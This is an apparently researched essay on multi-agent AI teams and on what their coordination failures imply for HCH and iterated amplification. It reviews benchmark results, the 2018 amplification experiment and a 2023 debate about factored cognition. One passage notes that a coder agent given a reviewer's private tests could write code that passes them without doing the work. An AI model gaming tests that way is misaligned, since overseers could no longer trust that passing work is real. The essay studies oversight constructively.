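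Benchmarks built around conflicts don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary work. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for conflicts in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a popular web framework. An agent running a model of roughly GPT-5's generation wrote each change separately, and the researchers checked whether merging the two caused any new test failures. It did in one of 834 runs. In tasks where the researchers deliberately changed a function that the agent's code relied on, GPT-5.5's work failed after merging in 97% of runs.

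The low figure probably understates the problem, because the researchers used changes that human developers had already reviewed and accepted, and kept only pairs whose original versions merged cleanly. Even so, it means that CooperBench's gaps apply to work chosen for its overlap. Xia and colleagues also found that a short, accurate message about the other change rescued 82% of the runs in the constructed tasks. But they wrote those messages from a finished change, and real agents would have to describe work still in progress.

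### Giving each role what it needs

A coding score doesn't show whether the orchestrator wrote a bad assignment or the subagent handled a good one badly. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests only the assignment. A model receives a project description, a list of 2 to 6 roles, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. It must give each role exactly what that role needs. In one version it lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes each role's prompt.

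One scenario has a dispatcher, a theorist, a coder, and separate reviewers for the theorist and the coder. The rules for reviewing the theory belong to the theorist's reviewer, not the theorist. Every scenario also includes a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, that might help the model being tested but is useless to every role.

Under PerspectiveGap's main score, a scenario fails if any role has a missing or extra piece. The public leaderboard covers 27 models, and the current paper covers 33. GPT-5.5 leads both with 62.0%, while the average in the paper is 17.2%.

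Successive models from the same company don't improve steadily. The table shows the all-or-nothing score, a partial-credit score that subtracts mistakes from correct placements, and the share of needed pieces that the roles received. The last two columns are averages of the published figures for the two versions of the test.

| Model | All or nothing | Partial credit | Needed pieces included |
|---|---|---|---|
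| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 75% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 92% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 86% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.1% | 81% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 84% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 74% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 70% | 76.0% |

Opus 4.8 is worse than Opus 4.7 by the main score but slightly better with partial credit. The two Sonnet models show the reverse. Whether newer Claude models are better or worse at delegation therefore depends on the measure.

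The last column matters more for mis-delegation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all gave the roles about 95% of what they needed. Their main scores rose and fell sharply mostly because of how much they added that a role didn't need. When GPT-5.6 Sol listed pieces for each role, it included the distractor about once per scenario, while GPT-5.5 did so about once in 43 scenarios.

Extra information is often harmless, but a coder who receives the private tests meant for a reviewer can write a program that passes them without doing the job properly. PerspectiveGap also counts it as a failure when a subagent receives a needless formatting tip, though the subagent will probably still do its work.

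The more worrying result is that orchestrators sometimes left the shared project background out of reviewer roles that needed it. The average over 27 models ranged from 17% to 45% of those roles, depending on the team's structure. A reviewer without this background gets clear instructions but doesn't know what the work is for.

The benchmark never runs the subagents, so it can't show how much damage these mistakes would do. It also fixes the roles, so it doesn't test whether a model can divide a job well. Its authors decided among themselves what each role needs. The scoring program looks for distinctive phrases, so it can count a good paraphrase as an omission. This may partly explain why it found only 57.6% of the needed pieces in the prompts Sonnet 5 wrote, even though Sonnet 5 included 94.4% of them when it only had to list them.

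Anthropic described similar mistakes in a working product, its multi-agent research system, in a 2025 engineering post. The lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

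The company was reporting on its own system and didn't give the rate of such failures before or after the change. Its report suggests that the model could write better assignments once someone told it what an assignment should contain. The post doesn't show whether later Claude models would do so without being told.

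## What agent teams can show about amplification trees

The performance of GPT-5.5 agents on CooperBench's coding tasks depended heavily on how they shared and merged their code. An amplification tree has no shared code to merge, so what we can learn about trees from such results depends on which features a team and a tree have in common.

### A team and a tree, feature by feature

The table compares two kinds of prompted team with the weak version of HCH, in which nodes exchange only questions and answers.

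| Feature | HCH | Orchestrator with isolated subagents | Peers who chat or edit the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Copies of one person | Copies of one model, or a mixture | Copies of one model, or a mixture |
| What a node sees | Its own question and the answers to its subquestions | The orchestrator sees the whole task, a subagent only its assignment | Its own part of the task and its partner's messages |
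| Shared history or environment | None | Often the same files and tools | A message log, and often the same program |
| Roles | Every node has the same job | The orchestrator divides the work and subagents do it | Usually equal |
| Budget | Limited time per person, unlimited people | Limited tokens and a few subagents | Limited turns or tokens, often two agents |
| Depth | Unlimited | Usually one level | No levels |
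| Asking again | A person can ask a new subquestion after each answer | The orchestrator can send another assignment | Either agent can ask at any time |
| Training | None in the ideal, but every round in the version Christiano hoped to build | None | None |

Copies of one model, like copies of one person, have the same knowledge and use words the same way, so a helper has a fair chance of working out what another copy meant. They may also share blind spots. If they do, a copy that checks another's answer is likely to miss the mistake.

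Agent teams differ most from amplification trees at the top, where the orchestrator has usually read the whole task and could often do it alone. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, from one incident in his own programming work, that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Garg's orchestrator delegates to save space in its context, whereas Hugh delegates questions he can't answer without help.

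Shared files and tools allow failures that a question tree can't have, such as two agents overwriting each other's work, but they can also help a team. A subagent with a vague assignment can open the project's files and work out what the job is for, and an agent that can run a test doesn't have to predict the result. Critics of HCH have pointed out that no amount of thinking makes up for missing evidence, and that measuring something often takes much less work than deducing it.

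Mistakes can accumulate as a tree gets deeper. If each handover preserves the purpose of a question 95% of the time, ten levels of delegation preserve it only about 60% of the time. A team that looks nearly perfect with one level of delegation could therefore still be too unreliable to use throughout a deep tree.

HCH can recover from an unclear question even though a helper can't question the person above. The helper can reply that the answer depends on, for example, the water temperature, and that person can then ask again with the temperature included. An orchestrator can do much the same, but its second assignment often goes to a new subagent with no memory of the first.

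These differences put the designs in a rough order, starting with the closest to HCH:

1. An orchestrator whose isolated subagents can create subagents of their own.
2. An orchestrator with a single level of isolated subagents.
3. Peers who discuss a question, which are more like strong HCH, where nodes can address each other directly.
4. Peers who edit the same program.

Some of the largest losses with recent models come from the bottom of this list. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.8, an orchestrator with two subagents scored close to a single agent, while peer agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages scored far below the single agent. But an orchestrator doesn't guarantee a small loss, since Yang and Shi's customer-service team had one and still did much worse than a single agent.

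### If agent teams fail, would HCH fail?

The argument that it would needs five premises:

1. Agent teams often fail at tasks that one agent with all the information can do.
2. The cause is the division of work, and not weak models or a poor set-up.
3. HCH divides work in the same way.
4. HCH has no means of preventing or repairing these failures that the teams lack.
5. A tree with such failures would be no use for answering hard questions.

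Premise 1 is true of many teams, but premise 2 is true of only some failures. GPT-5.5 peers did about twice as well on CooperBench when they could use shared git, so the way they shared code caused much of their original loss.

Premise 3 fails for merge conflicts because nodes in a question tree send answers up instead of editing anything. One person reads those answers side by side and writes a new one. The nearest equivalent to a merge conflict is a pair of answers with incompatible assumptions, such as hot water for the sugar and cold water for the salt. This is a real danger, but the person combining the answers can ask about the temperature before dividing one number by the other, whereas two programmers whose changes have broken a program can't fix it by asking each other what they meant.

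By contrast, a subquestion can lose its purpose in HCH exactly as it can in a team. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a result, also from 2026, in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

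For example, suppose the top node has to determine whether an assistant misled a customer about a refund. It assigns one helper to identify what the customer wanted, another to look up the refund policy, and a third to summarize the assistant's reply. All three answers can be correct even though no agent has checked the reply for a misleading omission.

Badly dividing a question among isolated helpers is enough to cause this kind of failure. It is a particular problem for amplification because Christiano wanted the tree to supervise other AI systems, and an overseer needs to notice deception. One result doesn't show that every way of dividing the question would fail. It might work better to have one helper list everything the customer would have wanted to know and another check the reply against that list, but someone has to think of dividing the question that way.

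HCH does have resources that most teams lack, which counts against premise 4. It can use any number of people to check one answer and can work slowly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that the copies can work one after another. This matters for the coding results because CooperBench's agents avoided the losses of parallel work when they took turns.

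Critics of HCH reply that extra checkers help only if the person at the top knows what to have them check. A perfect manager could get superb work out of a million copies, but Hugh is not a perfect manager. The criticism is fair for the refund example, where three more helpers given the same three subquestions would have changed nothing.

Premise 5 is the weakest. Christiano and colleagues require only that a team does better than a single copy of the model, even if it wastes a lot of effort. If ten copies together are 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. A large coordination gap therefore doesn't rule out amplification, because the gap measures the team against an agent that has the whole task and all the information, not against one unaided copy. The comparison also doesn't have to be at equal compute, since amplification deliberately uses much more compute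 for the team and then trains a fast model to match it.

Some results that look bad for teams are therefore acceptable for amplification. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a debate beat a single answer but lost to a vote over separate answers. The debate was a poor use of compute, but a model trained on its conclusions would still have had better examples than its own first attempts. (So would a model trained on the votes, and more cheaply.)

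Other results fail even this lenient test. In CooperBench, a pair of GPT-5 agents passed far fewer tasks than one agent did. Training GPT-5 on the pair's programs would give it worse examples than it could write alone.

### If strong teams succeed, would HCH work?

The more hopeful argument starts from results such as the nearly perfect scores of GPT-5's pairs in the mazes, or the GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent that did slightly better than one agent on CooperBench. To reach a conclusion about HCH, it must assume the following:

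1. Strong models succeed in teams because they divide and recombine work well.
2. The same skill would work on questions that no single node could answer.
3. It would also work through many levels of delegation.

The first assumption is hard to check when the agents are capable enough to do the whole task. If the member of a CooperBench team had misunderstood its assignment, the lead could have repaired the damage while merging the two features, because it could understand the entire program. A good final result could therefore come from a good division of the task or from a capable lead repairing a bad one. In an amplification tree, Hugh couldn't make that kind of repair to an answer on general relativity if he didn't know calculus.

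The way the coordination gap is measured creates a problem for the second assumption. The gap is defined only for tasks that one agent can attempt with all the information in one place, and the questions HCH is meant for have no such single-agent baseline. A gap of zero on every existing benchmark would be good news, but it would cover only questions within a single node's reach.

Some hard tasks may also be easy to hand over, which would make success on them less informative. One contributor to an online debate about the limits of language models suggested a test for this, in which Alice is fired halfway through a long project and replaced with Bob, a clever generalist who has never seen it. On some projects, Bob could carry on after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes. On others, Alice has spent weeks building an understanding of how things depend on each other, and Bob would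 have to rebuild most of it. A team could do well on many projects of the first kind without showing that it could divide up the second kind.

Researchers can make up for the missing baseline by choosing questions that they can answer but no single node can, and withholding the answers from the tree. The first experiment with iterated amplification worked this way.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei did the work at OpenAI, before language models could usefully plan or delegate. Their system combined X, a small neural network that learned to answer questions, with H, an "expert" that could split a question into easier ones and combine the answers. H was eventually meant to be a person, but here it was a short hand-written program.

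In one of the five tasks, there are 64 boxes, and each contains a slip with the number of a box, with no number repeated. You start at box 5, follow the slips from box to box, and have to say where you are after 13 jumps.

H can look inside one box at a time. It splits the question as follows:

1. It asks X where six jumps from box 5 lead. Say the answer is box 40.
2. It asks X where six jumps from box 40 lead. Say the answer is box 12.
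3. It looks in box 12 for the last jump and gives that number as the answer.

If σᵏ(x) is the box reached after k jumps from x, H uses σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for an even number of jumps and looks up one more slip for an odd number. H can follow two or three jumps without using X.

Four processes ran side by side during training:

1. H answered sampled questions with X's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer that H chose.
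2. A second network, H′, learned to imitate those choices, so that the system would not have to consult H so often.
3. H′ and X together answered many more questions.
4. X learned to give those answers directly, in one step.

At the start, X answered at random, so only the questions that H could handle alone got good answers. X learned to copy those. Once X had learned three-jump questions, H could use it to answer six-jump ones, and so on up to 63 jumps. At every stage, H and X together did a little better than X alone, and X kept learning from their answers. Training also began with small versions of each task, of size 8, and the size was raised towards 64 whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

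H's choices were far easier to collect than full answers. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains the network on the true answers, took tens of millions of examples.

| Task | What X must answer | Times the system consulted H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a number of jumps leads | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
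| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all values that match a pattern | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks about as well as a network that was given the true answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question.

Errors could have compounded from one level to the next. If X miscopied 1% of the answers at each level, every question needed two correct subanswers, and the errors were independent, about 27% of X's answers would be wrong by the fifth level, which covers questions of 32 to 63 jumps. In the experiment, accuracy dropped only slightly from level to level. One likely reason is that X kept improving on the easy questions while it learned the hard ones, so its mistakes on the easy ones became very rare.

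The experiment provides much less evidence about the bureaucracy worry. A helper can find the sixth jump from box 40 without knowing why it is needed. Each subquestion was self-contained, and a programmer had worked out in advance a way to divide the task that always gives the right answer. X could also read every box, and only H and H′ had a partial view. So the design excluded the failure in which a helper lacks context that someone else has. Christiano and colleagues say that their results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

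According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which presents the same work to a general audience, the method assumes that a person can identify the smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones. For example, a person defending a computer network might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact.

The question about interaction gives a tree a way to handle connections between parts, which the engineer in the product design debate thought a large team would miss. It helps when the person can tell that servers and routers might interact, but not when nobody suspects a connection.

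### What training on a tree's answers could change

Prompting does not change a model's underlying tendencies. GPT-6 Astra looked at a shared store a second time when its instructions included a reminder, but almost never did so without one. Repeating the task does not change these tendencies either, because each run starts from the same model. Training could improve or worsen them.

The first argument for improvement is that training discards the division into subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues describe. X learns only from pairs of questions and answers, so it may solve the problem in a completely different way, with everything in one context. It would then avoid failures such as ignoring a teammate or writing a bad assignment.

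The trained model may also be more reliable than the tree it learned from. A tree might answer a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, with scattered mistakes because a different message goes wrong in each run. If the trained model gives the answer that its examples most strongly support, it could be right nearly every time, since no single wrong answer comes up often enough to outweigh the right one.

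The same process preserves consistent mistakes. If a tree always leaves out the cook's cold drink, it will always compare how much salt and sugar dissolve and never how fast. A model trained on the tree's answers will learn to make that comparison in one step, so there will no longer be a log showing where the purpose was lost. This model will then be the helper in the next round.

An outside score could catch such a mistake, but Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks that don't have one. In their method, the goal is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers. A person who habitually leaves something out therefore trains the model to treat it as unimportant.

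The 2018 system also learned to divide questions separately from learning to answer them, using H′ for the first and X for the second. If H had tended to write subquestions without stating their purpose, H′ would have copied that habit, and further training of X would not have corrected it. Improving how a team delegates requires training on the assignments themselves, or on rewards that depend on them.

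This suggests using prompts that work to generate training data. The four instructions in *The Collaboration Tax* closed part of the gap between pairs and single agents. If developers trained a model on the conversations those instructions produced, it might ask specific questions and recheck its partner's reasoning without being told to. Training it only on the final answers would make it better at the puzzles but might not make it a better partner.

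### Models trained on teamwork in 2026

In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) ran a cycle that looks a lot like amplification and distillation. Several models answer questions together, each model then trains on the group's answers, and the improved models form a new group. They repeated this for three rounds and tested the results on 15 datasets.

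The individual models improved by 8.0% on average, and the groups by 14.9%. The 14.9% compares the group after training with the same kind of group before training, so it doesn't measure the advantage of a group over one model.

The models were small, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, and little of the collaboration resembled a tree. In the main tests, the models worked together in four ways:

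- A router sent each question to the model most likely to answer it well.
- The models debated and revised their answers.
- The system averaged the models' predictions for each next word.
- The system merged the models' internal weights into one model.

None of the four methods split a question into subquestions. Routing had the best average result after training (53.4), and debate, the method closest to an agent team, came third (50.3).

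The scores for debate also raise doubts about where the gains came from. These are results for three specialised versions of one model, using the simplest kind of distillation:

| Test | Single models: before, after | Debating group: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 65.6, 68.2 | 55.5, 60.5 |
| TableMWP (word problems with tables) | 61.9, 72.5 | 42.5, 69.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.4, 82.0 | 81.3, 82.1 |
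| TheoremQA (university science) | 27.9, 33.6 | 30.3, 39.1 |

On MATH and TheoremQA, the group started out better than its average member, as amplification requires. It started out 10 points worse on MMLU-Redux and 19 points worse on TableMWP. Even so, the single models improved after training on the group's answers, and they still scored higher than the group afterwards.

Copying a weaker teacher can't by itself explain a model's improvement. Perhaps the training mainly taught the models to lay out their answers in a form that the tests accept. Some of the gain may also come from selection, because Feng and colleagues kept whichever round did best on a set of questions with known answers. Their loop beats three other multi-model methods, but a comparison with one model trained on its own answers, with the same selection, would show more clearly what collaboration contributed.

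One of their findings bears on questions beyond any single node. Every model and the group failed some problems at the start, but in later rounds the models or the group solved a good number of them. Amplification should produce this result, but it is weak evidence because the models' answers are partly random. Some of the initial failures will have been bad luck, and a second attempt would solve a few of those problems without any training.

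*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a definition that helps decide whether work like this counts as amplification. It defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). The human need not be present every time, and the 2018 experiment used a program in the human's place.

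Feng and colleagues' loop has the repeated imitation but nothing that fully replaces the human. In amplification, the human decides what a good answer is by choosing the subquestions and combining the results. Known answers partly filled that role in the loop, since they were also used to train the router. The loop is evidence that models can improve over a few rounds of training on a group's output, but not that dividing a hard question works.

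Other projects train models to divide the work. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) is the closest to HCH in structure. It trains one model to act at every node of a tree, so the same model learns when to delegate, how to word a subtask and how to combine what its copies return. Training can therefore correct poor delegation, because a badly worded subtask leads to a worse result and a lower reward.

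In most of its experiments, however, the subtasks look like smaller versions of the whole task. A tree for real questions would also need quite different subtasks, such as finding a source, checking a claim or repairing a program. The researchers trained a separate model for each domain, so it isn't clear whether a model that learns to divide one kind of work can divide another.

*E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and leaves the agents that carry out its plans unchanged. The system tries several ways of dividing the same task and rewards those that perform well, run efficiently and are complete, meaning that the plan is well formed and the agents can execute it. The three subquestions about the refund would pass the completeness check. Only the performance reward could reveal that they were the wrong questions, and it works only if someone can already tell whether the final answer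 is right.

In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator specifies each subagent by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. Listing the context separately at least makes the orchestrator's omissions from it visible. The orchestrator learns by imitating expert examples, so it will be only as careful about what it includes in the context as those examples are.

None of these three projects is amplification as defined in 2020, because none trains a single model to replace the tree. But they offer evidence on whether a model can learn to divide work well, which both sides of the old debate had to guess. *Recursive Agent Optimization* suggests that a model can learn this when the subtasks resemble the whole task and someone can score the result, but amplification needs models to learn it even when neither condition holds.

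### A fair early test, or the wrong object?

Few people have argued directly about whether prompted teams are evidence for or against HCH, but Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, came close in 2023.

Christiano thought the most plausible way to get from weak AI systems to trustworthy superhuman ones was to build agents from language models by dividing tasks into steps that people can understand. He saw such agents as essentially what he had described in 2015 and 2016. To him, the obvious plan was to improve a model's performance with step-by-step reasoning and decomposition, then distil the result back into the model. On this view, today's agent teams are an early, crude version of the amplification step, which is a reason to study how they fail.

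Christiano also made a forecast that can be tested with agent teams. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up a task and hiding context from the parts would obviously improve performance by about as much as step-by-step reasoning does. The results so far are not encouraging, since even the best kind of team in Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks clearly beat a single agent only on financial research. But the models tested were no stronger than GPT-5, and Christiano set no date for his forecast.

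Habryka objected that this picture described only a narrow class of agents. He distinguished prompts that help a model think from real factored cognition, where a separate process solves a subproblem and passes the result back up. He knew of no fair example in which factored cognition beat a good prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing code within a structure of several components, and Habryka agreed that it was a good example.

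His larger point was that developers would probably stop building agents this way. He expected them to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding only the outcome. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, and their subtasks might make little sense to a person. If so, prompted teams are the wrong thing to study, because neither the strongest agents nor any tree made from them would work the same way. Christiano, however, expected that agents trained end to end would still produce subtasks that people could follow, at least on the surface.

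Developments since then have partly supported Habryka's view. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and some people in the same online circles have asked whether this means that language models were never good enough at reasoning for amplification to work. Others reply that this training has a lot in common with amplification. Much of it lets a model work something out slowly and then teaches it to get there faster, which is the distillation half of Christiano's cycle. But a program that checks answers provides an outside score, which amplification was supposed to do without.

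Sceptics have also used the link between HCH and agent teams. In a debate about the pace of AI progress, one participant predicted that structures of cooperating agents would keep disappointing people for the reasons Wentworth had given against HCH, namely that dividing a problem well is hard and designers can't treat it as an afterthought. This prediction applies an argument about the tree directly to the team, so it assumes that a prompted team is a fair test of the tree.

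The two views are easier to reconcile for particular failures than for whole designs. When orchestrators in PerspectiveGap left the project's background out of the reviewers' instructions, they did what Yudkowsky and Wentworth feared a node in HCH would do, and the team's software did not cause the omission. Such results fairly test how well a model writes subquestions without practice, but not how well a tree would work after its nodes had practised for many rounds, because practice might remove the omission or pass it on, unnoticed, to every later model.
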